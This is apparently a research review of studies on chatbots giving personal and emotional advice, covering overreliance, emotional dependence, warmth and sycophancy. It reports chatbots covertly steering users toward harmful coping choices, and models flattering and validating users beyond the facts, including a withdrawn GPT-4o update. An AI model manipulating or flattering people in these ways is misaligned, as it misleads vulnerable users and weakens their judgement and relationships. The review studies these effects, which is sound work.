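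The experiment closest to personal advice used a chatbot designed to mislead people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave participants emotional dilemmas with one good way of coping and three harmful ones, such as blaming themselves. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a chatbot. They switched to a harmful choice in 42.3% of cases when the chatbot covertly promoted one, compared with 12.8% when it was neutral. Yet 86.4% found the manipulative chatbot helpful, almost the same as the 87.1% for the neutral one.

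The dilemmas were hypothetical, and the researchers screened out people whose health made them vulnerable to distress. A chatbot that gives bad advice by mistake may also be less persuasive than one with a hidden aim. But a chatbot given both a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics was no better at changing people's choices than one given only the hidden aim.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) examined mistakes that GPT-3 made on its own when answering real patients' medical questions. Doctors sorted the AI answers by accuracy. Other participants then imagined they were the patient and rated how likely they would be to follow each answer, from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.00 for accurate AI answers, 3.85 for inaccurate ones and 3.68 for doctors' answers, and did not differ significantly. GPT-3 is several generations out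 of date, but newer models write at least as fluently, so their mistakes are probably no easier for a layperson to spot.

People reject some obviously bad advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested advice on everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. Recommendations with good reasons were no more persuasive than recommendations with none, though absurd reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive. In another experiment, a chatbot that had just given inappropriate, rambling advice was as persuasive on the next dilemma as one that had given good advice. People seemed to judge each reply only by whether it looked good enough.

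Quizzes are less realistic, but they let researchers measure the overreliance rate directly. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School did this in a study described in The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice, two of which are in the table. The advice was wrong a quarter of the time.

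| Experiment | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shaw and Nave | 93% | 80% | 13 points |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, first version | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, fourth version | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

In all three cases, people followed wrong advice only slightly less often than correct advice. Changing how the advice was presented affected how much of it people followed, but hardly improved their ability to tell good advice from bad. If personal advice works the same way, the assumption behind the figure of 7,300 is only slightly too pessimistic.

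People can learn to distrust a bad adviser, but they may need someone to tell them when it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time in the fifth conversation, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without that feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right, so the worse chatbot was at least as persuasive.

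Jones and colleagues also found that trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Most personal advice comes with little such feedback. Someone who follows a chatbot's suggestion to confront their sister may wait months to find out whether it was a good idea. The participants in the first experiment were psychology students, and the questions were hard enough that many were guessing. But distressed people may also be unsure of their own judgement, which could make them similarly easy to persuade.

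Wrong advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions about obscure film details that the AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to AI reduced correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

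For someone in distress, "I don't know yet" is often a good answer, because it leaves time to sleep on a decision or ask a friend. Film trivia is a poor model for deciding whether to leave a partner, since people know far more about their own lives than about films. But if a confident reply has even part of the same effect on personal decisions, it could lead someone who is unsure to decide before talking to anyone.

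Financial incentives made participants somewhat more careful. When they earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, they consulted the AI less and got more answers right, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. People may be even more careful when their health or marriage depends on the answer. The UK trial found no clear sign of this, although its data are also consistent with a small drop in how often people followed the advice as the stakes rose.

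### Making people think first

Designers can add steps, called cognitive forcing functions, that make people stop and think before they accept advice. They come from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a required second diagnosis interrupts a hasty judgement. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier work found that people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. But people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

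One common idea is to have people decide before they see the advice. This can't be enough by itself, because many participants changed their minds even though those in Jones and colleagues' experiments had already answered every question and those in Sabour and colleagues' had already rated their options. Deciding first may still help, since neither team tested what happens without it. But *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some research found such measures could make people defer to AI even more.

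A chatbot could also state how uncertain it is. Ibrahim and colleagues report that signals of uncertainty affect how much people rely on AI, but that language models still can't reliably estimate when they are wrong. Like a label saying that AI wrote the answer, a warning on every reply can't help people tell good advice from bad, and they may learn to ignore it. Luettgau and colleagues told every participant to treat the chatbot's advice with caution, but three quarters of those who got personal advice said they followed it.

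Delays and extra effort have clearer drawbacks. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six obstacles with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One made users draft their own answer before the chatbot replied. Another hid the reply and showed it for only 15 seconds at a time, and in a third the chatbot answered only with questions. All six made people feel more ownership of what they wrote, but they also took longer and felt like more work. The researchers had already dropped a version with a long wait because it risked feeling like a punishment.

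These drawbacks would be greater for someone in distress. One of the six versions showed the reply only while the user held down four keys, which would be unreasonable to ask of someone having a panic attack. Another required at least 20 words before it would answer, and a person who is exhausted or frightened may manage only "I can't do this". Someone who gives up on the chatbot might call a friend or a helpline, or might get no help. Chen and Gero did not study overreliance or people in crisis, so their results don't show how often either would happen.

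Even a measure that reduces overreliance can do more harm than good if most of the advice is sound. Suppose it cuts the overreliance rate from 80% to 40%, but also lowers the share of sound advice people follow from 90% to 80%. As in the earlier example, missing a sound suggestion loses 1 point and following an unsound one loses 20.

| Unsound suggestions per 100 | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Overall effect |
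| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 × 0.4 × 20 = 80 | 90 × 0.1 × 1 = 9 | 71 points better |
| 1 | 1 × 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 99 × 0.1 × 1 = 9.9 | 1.9 points worse |

When one suggestion in 100 is unsound, the measure makes people slightly worse off, even before counting the annoyance. If that one suggestion were to stop taking essential medication, and following it meant a loss of 200 points, the measure would again be well worth having. So it makes more sense to slow people down before a few risky decisions than before every sleep tip.

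To do this, a chatbot has to identify which suggestions are risky. When a filter can tell that advice is harmful, as the one in the UK trial often could, it is better to remove the advice than to ask the user to think twice about it. Extra steps are more useful when the right answer depends on information the chatbot doesn't have, such as whether to quit a job or move back in with a parent. Before giving an opinion, the chatbot could ask what the person was already leaning towards and who else they had talked to. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) gave students four sound and four flawed writing suggestions and required some of them to justify each decision to accept or reject one. Researchers could use the same design with advice about everyday problems, keeping the flaws harmless, to test whether the extra questions help people reject bad suggestions or just make them follow fewer suggestions,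 good and bad.

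## Emotional dependence and contact with other people

Asking more questions before giving advice does not help someone who depends emotionally on the chatbot or has stopped calling friends because of it. Several randomised trials have studied these problems. In most, weeks of daily conversation with a chatbot made little difference to how lonely the average person felt. But warm or personal conversations left people somewhat more attached to chatbots and more willing to confide in them. Regular users who gave up AI for two weeks saw more of other people and felt slightly less lonely.

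### Four weeks of daily conversation

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to talk about personal prompts, non-personal prompts or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

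Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on these outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavier use may not have caused this, because participants were randomly assigned to voice or text but chose how long to keep talking after the required five minutes. For example, someone whose partner moves out in the second week will probably be lonelier by the fourth and also talk to the chatbot more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't remove this problem, because the break-up came later. To find out whether heavy use makes people lonelier, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, such as 5 minutes a day for some people and 45 for others.

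Like the UK trial of personal advice, this trial had no group without a chatbot, so it could not detect a harm that was equal in all nine groups. The null result suggests that voice and topic have little effect on loneliness and dependence over a month, but it can't show that daily chatting is harmless.

The researchers analysed 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, leaving out those who withdrew, skipped daily tasks or surveys, or used the chatbot too little. Anyone who found the conversations upsetting and stopped would be missing from the results.

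### Whom people would confide in afterwards

The same trial did change whom people said they would talk to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed participants' answers, before and after the four weeks, about whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a person. Participants could say yes to both.

| Type of conversation | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
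| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Conversations about personal matters moved people towards AI and away from other people, while conversations about neutral topics had almost no effect. Shi and colleagues assigned the topics, so the topics are the likely cause. The evidence is slightly weaker because the personal group started out much keener on AI than the neutral group, by a wider margin than chance would normally produce in groups of roughly 330. Different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. When the researchers adjusted for the starting preference, the difference remained.

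Much shorter contact had a similar effect in two further experiments with 944 people. Participants chose whether to discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, but the researchers then assigned them to one at random. After five minutes with ChatGPT or Claude, 70.1% said they would pick an AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who spent five minutes with a stranger. The shift also appeared among people who had originally chosen a stranger.

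Those participants had some reason to be disappointed with humans, because the stranger they chatted with gave less emotional support than they had expected, while the AI gave more. But as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, a stranger in an online study is a poor proxy for a close friend or relative. The study also recorded only what people said they would do and did not check whom they later turned to for support. Even in the personal group, nearly three quarters said they would choose a person.

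### Warmer chatbots and stronger attachment

A chatbot's manner matters as well as its topics. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this with the UK AI Security Institute. They had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot came in five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed a growing interest in the user.

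All five versions ran on the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations to make it seek a relationship, or subtracted to make it avoid one. This let them vary the chatbot's warmth by measured amounts. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, and to use a chatbot that either remembered earlier conversations or didn't.

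People who talked to the warm versions of the chatbot became more attached than those who talked to the cold ones. On scales from 0 to 100, they scored 6 points higher on sadness when conversations ended, 10 points higher on feeling that the chatbot understood them, and 6 points higher on intending to seek AI companionship in future. They did not find the warm versions more helpful. People became most attached to a moderately warm version, while the warmest put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to the version that produced the most attachment.

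This attachment brought no measurable benefit. After four weeks, people with warm and cold chatbots did not differ significantly in loneliness, social connection or emotional health, a score built from questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being. People assigned to emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed policy, and had very slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations). Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot only once. Policy discussions seemed to help a little and emotional ones to make no difference, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to that comparison at random.

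The researchers also looked for people who increasingly wanted the chatbot while liking it less, which they treat as a sign that dependency is forming. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. However, the classification depends on whether two scores rose or fell over a month. If rises and falls were equally common and the two scores were unrelated, a quarter of people would fit the pattern by chance.

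The comparison between groups is more informative, because chance patterns should be about equally common in each. For every 23 people who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person fitted the pattern. When the conversations were also emotional, there was one more for every 11 people. The trial stopped after a month, so it is unknown whether such people go on to have trouble coping without a chatbot.

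### Chatbots compared with strangers and journals

A chatbot might be better than nothing for a lonely person, even if it can't replace a good friend. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) tested this with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Sam's design drew on research into what makes relationships work.

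Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups. The setting favoured the human partner, because two new students at the same university have plenty in common and can meet for coffee. The result might be different for a housebound person of 70. Still, the chatbot did no better than a one-sentence journal, which is weak support for the idea that AI company relieves loneliness.

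*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a longer trial with a similar result. In it, 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Users who wanted more social connection tended to see the companion as more human, and those who saw it that way were more likely to say that it had affected their dealings with people.

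Chatbots may work better when they are designed for one specific task. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a sustained fall in distress after a single session with a chatbot that helped people rethink their beliefs about a break-up. The control group only filled in questionnaires, so attention and expectation may account for some of the difference. But people have little opportunity to become dependent on a chatbot they are meant to use only once.

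### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also take AI away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned about half to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the other half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and detected any message sent from the person's ChatGPT account, including from a phone.

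Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks than in the other group. This is a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who gave up AI was less lonely than about 54% of the other group. They also had more contact with others in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Giving up AI had no significant effect on their mood, their wider well-being or how long they worked.

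Few of these people had been using ChatGPT as a confidant. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. If ChatGPT was displacing contact with other people, it was probably doing so mostly through ordinary questions, such as a request for a recipe that someone might otherwise have asked their mother for. In written comments, 7.7% of the people who gave up AI mentioned turning to others for things they would have asked it, and 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. But 42.3% noticed little or no change in their social lives.

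Two weaknesses in the trial could have produced an effect this small. By the final survey, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group. If the less lonely members of the one-day group were more likely to leave, the gap would look bigger than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the uneven drop-out and got similar estimates, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. The two-week group also stood to earn a bonus of $80 for staying off AI, against $5.71 for the one-day group. Everyone knew what they had given up, and some may have looked for benefits to justify the effort.

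Heavy daily users did not gain more from stopping than light users, which fits poorly with the idea that each extra hour makes people lonelier. People with older accounts did gain more, perhaps because the habit of asking other people fades slowly.

These results also come from fairly ordinary users who were not selected for distress. A person without friends or colleagues might have nobody else to ask when the chatbot goes away.

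### Displacement or a bridge to people

Some people contact a friend or a professional because a chatbot encouraged them to. The best evidence for this is still the Mexican trial of Mindsurf, in which women with the app were more likely to see a therapist. Survey evidence is more recent but weaker.

A survey of 1,500 people aged 18 to 24, published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026, found that 34% had ever used a chatbot for support. These users talked more to friends and family than non-users did, but were no more likely to seek professional help. The first result suggests that people who use chatbots for support generally talk to other people too. It doesn't show that chatbots make people more sociable, since people who like to talk about their feelings may do so with both chatbots and other people.

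The result on professional help is harder to interpret. People who bring their troubles to chatbots are more distressed on average, so we would expect them to see professionals more often. Chatbots may have replaced some appointments, or these young people may have wanted help and been unable to get or afford it. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with a survey unless they ask people what they tried first.

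*AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that, in the survey of adolescents in England, chatbot use was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people. But here too, AI seemed to supplement the usual sources of support. A teenager who uses both a chatbot and a school counsellor would fit this description even if they now saw the counsellor half as often as before.

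Adults' accounts of their own use suggest the same. According to Drexel University (2026), researchers who analysed millions of Reddit posts found that most users saw AI as a supplement to therapy, though some worried about becoming emotionally dependent on it. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, estimated that about 1.4% of the Reddit discussion they collected concerned compulsive reliance on ChatGPT. They found the posts by searching for words related to flattery and agreement, and then counted terms, so the figure does not measure the share of users who have the problem. People with a serious problem may also not recognise it, or may be too ashamed to post about it.

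Bridging matters most in a crisis. Ajmani and colleagues regard turning to a chatbot in a crisis as a form of seeking help, and so as a sign that the person is willing to act. They borrow a model from psychology in which people move in stages from not considering a change, to preparing for it, to acting. On this view, a good reply leaves someone readier to take a positive step, such as calling a friend, and less likely to act on an intention to harm themselves. This standard is sensible, and more demanding than giving a helpline number. But the paper relies on people's recollections, and the researchers recruited respondents through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a charity, so people who had lost touch with all human help were unlikely to see the invitation.

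Users of companion apps seem worse off. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described them as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217.

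The researchers describe a path in which chatbot use reduces human contact, which in turn lowers well-being. But the second survey measured all three at the same time, so the cause could run the other way, and unhappy people could be withdrawing from others and talking to a character instead. The estimated effect along this path was also tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations, and almost two thirds of the original participants did not return.

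Researchers at the University of Sussex make the opposite claim, that closeness is what makes a chatbot work. *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close* (Welstead, 2025) describes an analysis of feedback from 4,000 Wysa users. Those who felt close to the app reported more confidence and energy. The researchers describe a loop in which people disclose something personal, feel safe and grateful, and then disclose more. They warn that users could get stuck in such a loop with nobody challenging a dangerous belief.

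The Sussex finding is compatible with the worries about dependence, since people can feel close to an app without depending on it. But user feedback is weak evidence that closeness helps, because people who feel better are likely to praise the app and people who found it useless tend to leave without writing anything. When Kirk and colleagues randomly varied how warm chatbots were, greater warmth increased attachment but didn't change mental health. Unlike Wysa, their chatbot had no therapeutic method, so closeness might still help people keep doing an exercise that works. A trial could test this by comparing warm and plain versions of one app with the same exercises.

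### How many users show signs of reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, as Ajmani and colleagues note. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI gave the same percentage for users who seemed to have a heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The two groups may overlap, but the matching percentages are a coincidence.

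Estimates of rare events depend heavily on how well software detects them. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would flag 800,000 people by mistake each week. It would also miss anyone who hid what they meant or never raised the subject. Attachment is probably especially hard to detect, because a person can depend heavily on ChatGPT while asking it only everyday questions, such as what to cook for dinner.

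The figures also don't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. In 2023, 12.8 million American adults, about one in twenty, seriously considered suicide, and many of them would have talked to a chatbot had they been using one. The estimate does show the scale of the responsibility. If ChatGPT responded badly to only 1% of those 1.2 million people, 12,000 people a week would get a bad reply at a moment when it could matter a great deal.

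### When the chatbot changes or disappears

Like Replika's users after it removed a feature, some users of GPT-4o were distressed when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people had found GPT-4o unusually warm, and some protested that they had lost a friend or a source of support. Within days, OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers. The protests show that some people had become strongly attached to one model, but not how many, because contented users had no reason to write in and some of those who complained just preferred GPT-4o for their work.

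Results from controlled trials are less alarming. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness about conversations ending rose in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. The researchers offered everyone an optional goodbye, which took extra time, and 44% accepted. Those who accepted had reported much more sadness at the end of conversations than those who declined. But some people accepted out of politeness, and many people said goodbye after a single conversation.

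The trial by Zhao and colleagues comes close to the direct test of dependence suggested earlier, which was to take the chatbot away and see who has trouble coping. On average, two weeks without AI did not significantly worsen participants' mood. This is good evidence that most regular ChatGPT users can manage without it. It is much weaker evidence about the minority who can't, because everyone who joined had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who needs a chatbot to get to sleep would probably have refused.

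A company that plans to withdraw a model could learn more by first moving a random tenth of users to the new model and asking those users and the rest how they are coping. It could also give people notice, as a therapist does before moving away.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Several families have sued AI companies after the death of a young person who had confided in a chatbot. In one of the best-known cases, the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI has denied that it caused his death. Ajmani and colleagues write that a limited number of such cases are publicly documented, and that it is unclear how common they are or what causes them.

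A complaint is one side's account, which a court has not yet examined. Where it quotes chat records, it can be strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote, although lawyers choose the extracts that help their client. A complaint can also reveal failures that testers missed, such as replies that get worse over months of conversation. A trial can provide more evidence, since both sides have to produce documents and answer questions. If the parties settle, though, the court usually makes no finding about what happened.

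Establishing that a chatbot caused a death is much harder. The person may have talked to it more because they were already getting worse, and nobody can observe what they would have done without it. A death can also have several causes, and a chatbot's failure to direct someone to help may be one of them. Courts and scientists assess such questions differently.

Lawsuits can't show how common these deaths are either, because they leave out people who had similar conversations and survived, and people whose deaths a chatbot prevented. Kirk and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots have eased some users' suicidal thoughts, and people helped in this way have no reason to sue.

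Reviews of published research also cannot easily establish cause. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, describes a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that draws on existing studies and links emotional relationships with chatbots to worsening symptoms, harmful advice and self-harm. The paper also mentions benefits, such as short-term relief from loneliness. The article's headline makes a stronger claim, that chatbots are apparently causing serious harm. The cases are serious enough to justify precautions now, even though nobody can yet measure the risk.

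### Measures against dependence

In August 2025 OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users reminders to take a break during long sessions. These might help someone who has lost track of time, but they are less suited to emotional dependence, which can develop without long sessions. The people in Kirk and colleagues' trial became more attached through conversations of five to ten minutes, which would have been too short to trigger the reminders.

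Chatbots could also encourage people to talk to someone they know. Shi and colleagues recommend this whenever a conversation turns emotional, but they did not test it. In their data, the more often ChatGPT gave someone details of where to find support, the more likely that person was to prefer AI afterwards, and the less likely to prefer a human. This is probably because ChatGPT offers such details to people who are sharing problems, and sharing problems was itself associated with a shift towards AI. Still, the details evidently weren't enough to reverse the shift.

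The wording and timing of a prompt to contact someone probably matter. Ajmani and colleagues point out that few people call a helpline when a website shows them the number without regard to their situation. If a user has mentioned a sister, a chatbot could ask whether she knows about the problem and offer to help write to her. A similar question about family or friends could hurt someone who has neither, and suggesting a local group or a support line would be kinder. Some services can also pass a conversation to staff in a crisis. To find out whether prompts work, researchers would have to assign them at random and count actual calls and visits, since people may not make the calls they say they intend to make.

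There is better evidence for making chatbots less warm, which Kirk and colleagues in effect tested. Users became less attached to the colder versions, found them just as helpful, and were in no worse mental health after a month. Removing the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made little difference. But a chatbot can be too cold. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Someone in acute distress might take a curt reply as a rejection and stop looking for help.

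Companies have a commercial reason to keep chatbots warm. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on the 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. A company that compares models by users' reactions to single conversations will therefore tend to pick the warmer one, and would need to follow the same users for weeks to see how much of its appeal fades.

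## Advice that agrees with the user

People find warm chatbots more engaging and tend to prefer ones that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support. In experiments, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they trusted the chatbot more. Anthropic reports that its newer models are less sycophantic, although it used its own models to measure this. The experiments tested the general public, so they are only indirect evidence about people who are ill or in crisis.

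### Why chatbots agree too much

Developers shape a chatbot's manner partly by having people compare two replies to the same message, then adjusting the model to produce more replies like the one they preferred. The raters judge a reply when they read it, so their ratings don't measure whether the advice later helps the user, for example by improving their marriage.

*Sweet Talkers* (2026), a paper on AI advice about romantic relationships, cites earlier research in which human raters often preferred a sycophantic reply to a truthful correction, as did models trained on their ratings. Other researchers found that asking "Are you sure?" could make models change their answer 46% of the time.

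Even a mild preference for agreement can have a large effect. In a simplified version of a common training method, the odds that a model agrees change like this:

odds after training = odds before training × (share of raters who prefer agreement / share who prefer honesty)^k

The exponent k is larger when the developer pushes the model harder towards high ratings. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to agree or disagree, 60% of raters prefer agreement, and k is 10. The odds of agreement become (0.6 / 0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1, so the model agrees about 98% of the time. Developers also reward other things, such as accuracy, which limits the effect.

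OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

A chatbot also has only the user's account of a situation, whereas a friend may have met the user's partner or remember similar problems in the past. It also makes assumptions about what the user wants. *Social Priors* (2026) cites research in which models validated users more when they assumed the user wanted emotional support (a correlation of 0.62). Changing a model's internal representation of such assumptions changed how sycophantic it was, so the assumptions seem to be part of the cause. Models are more likely to assume that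 a distressed user wants emotional support, so that user may get more validation than a calm person asking the same question.

### One complaint, two replies

Suppose a woman writes: "I had a panic attack on Friday and my boyfriend went out with his friends anyway. I haven't answered his messages since. I'm right to ignore him, aren't I?" Here are two invented replies:

- **Validating:** "Your feelings are completely valid. You needed him and he chose his friends. You deserve someone who puts you first, and protecting your peace is the right call."
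- **Supportive but honest:** "That sounds frightening, and I can see why you felt let down. Did he know how bad it was when he left? If he didn't, he may have no idea why you've gone quiet. You could tell him what Friday was like for you before you decide what it means."

Both replies accept that she is hurt. The first also endorses her silence and her interpretation of his motives, though she never said whether he knew about the attack. The second treats that interpretation as uncertain.

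*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes ELEPHANT, a test researchers use to measure these differences. It scores whether a model affirms the user's perspective or behaviour, softens its criticism, accepts the user's description of the situation, and takes the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is. To check the last of these, researchers can give the model the same quarrel from both points of view. If it tells a woman she was right to ignore her boyfriend, but tells the boyfriend she was wrong, it is just agreeing with whoever is asking.

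An honest reply needn't favour the boyfriend. If he had threatened her, ignoring his messages might be safest, and a chatbot that urged her to contact him could put her in danger. That is a good reason for a chatbot to ask questions before taking a side.

### How often models endorse what users do

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, March 2026).

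The 49% figure appears to be a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper labels each model with its difference from that rate, and these differences average 48. If they are percentage points, the models endorsed about 87% of actions, more than twice the human rate. A relative increase of 49% would put them at only 58%.

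The rate also leaves out replies that took no clear side. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 requests counted. The rate shows which way models lean when they give a verdict, but not how often they give one. In the paper's 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues argue that a seemingly neutral reply can act as approval, for example when a model helps with a plan without questioning it. They got similar results when they also counted implicit approval.

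The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They picked only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The paper compares this with a human rate of 0%, which results from that selection. Individual readers probably disagreed about many of the posts. On a third set, statements about harmful acts such as lying or forging a signature, the models endorsed 47% of the acts on which they took a side.

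### What an agreeable reply changes

Cheng and colleagues then ran three randomised experiments with 2,405 Americans. They preregistered all three, meaning that they committed to their methods in advance.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where Reddit users had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and the second varied whether the researchers attributed it to a person or an AI. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past in eight rounds of live chat with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model.

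The table shows how the sycophantic groups differed from the others, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Likelihood of returning to the adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, source varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
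| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

Repairing the conflict meant apologising, taking the initiative to improve things or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm views. But in their letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

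Neither a warm tone nor the belief that an AI had written the reply significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make peace, although people trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser more objective, which is worrying because many described the sycophantic models as fair or honest.

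All these figures compare agreeing replies with disapproving ones. The experiments had no neutral group, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. So we can't tell how much of the gap came from sycophantic replies making people surer of themselves and how much from critical replies making them doubt. It is also unclear who was right in the conflicts discussed in the live chats, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous, low-stakes ones. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

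*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on why people choose agreeable AI, describes a similar experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) that included an ordinary chatbot. The 438 participants discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated them, one that challenged them, or one with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and explained their thinking at greater length. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, which suggests that the sycophantic chatbots in such experiments behave much like the ones people normally use.

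### What "dependence" means in the *Science* paper

The title of Cheng and colleagues' paper claims that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence". The study measured participants' trust in the model and how likely they thought they were to return to it with similar questions. In the live chats, participants rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher for the sycophantic model. But people can plan to return to something because they like it, without being dependent on it.

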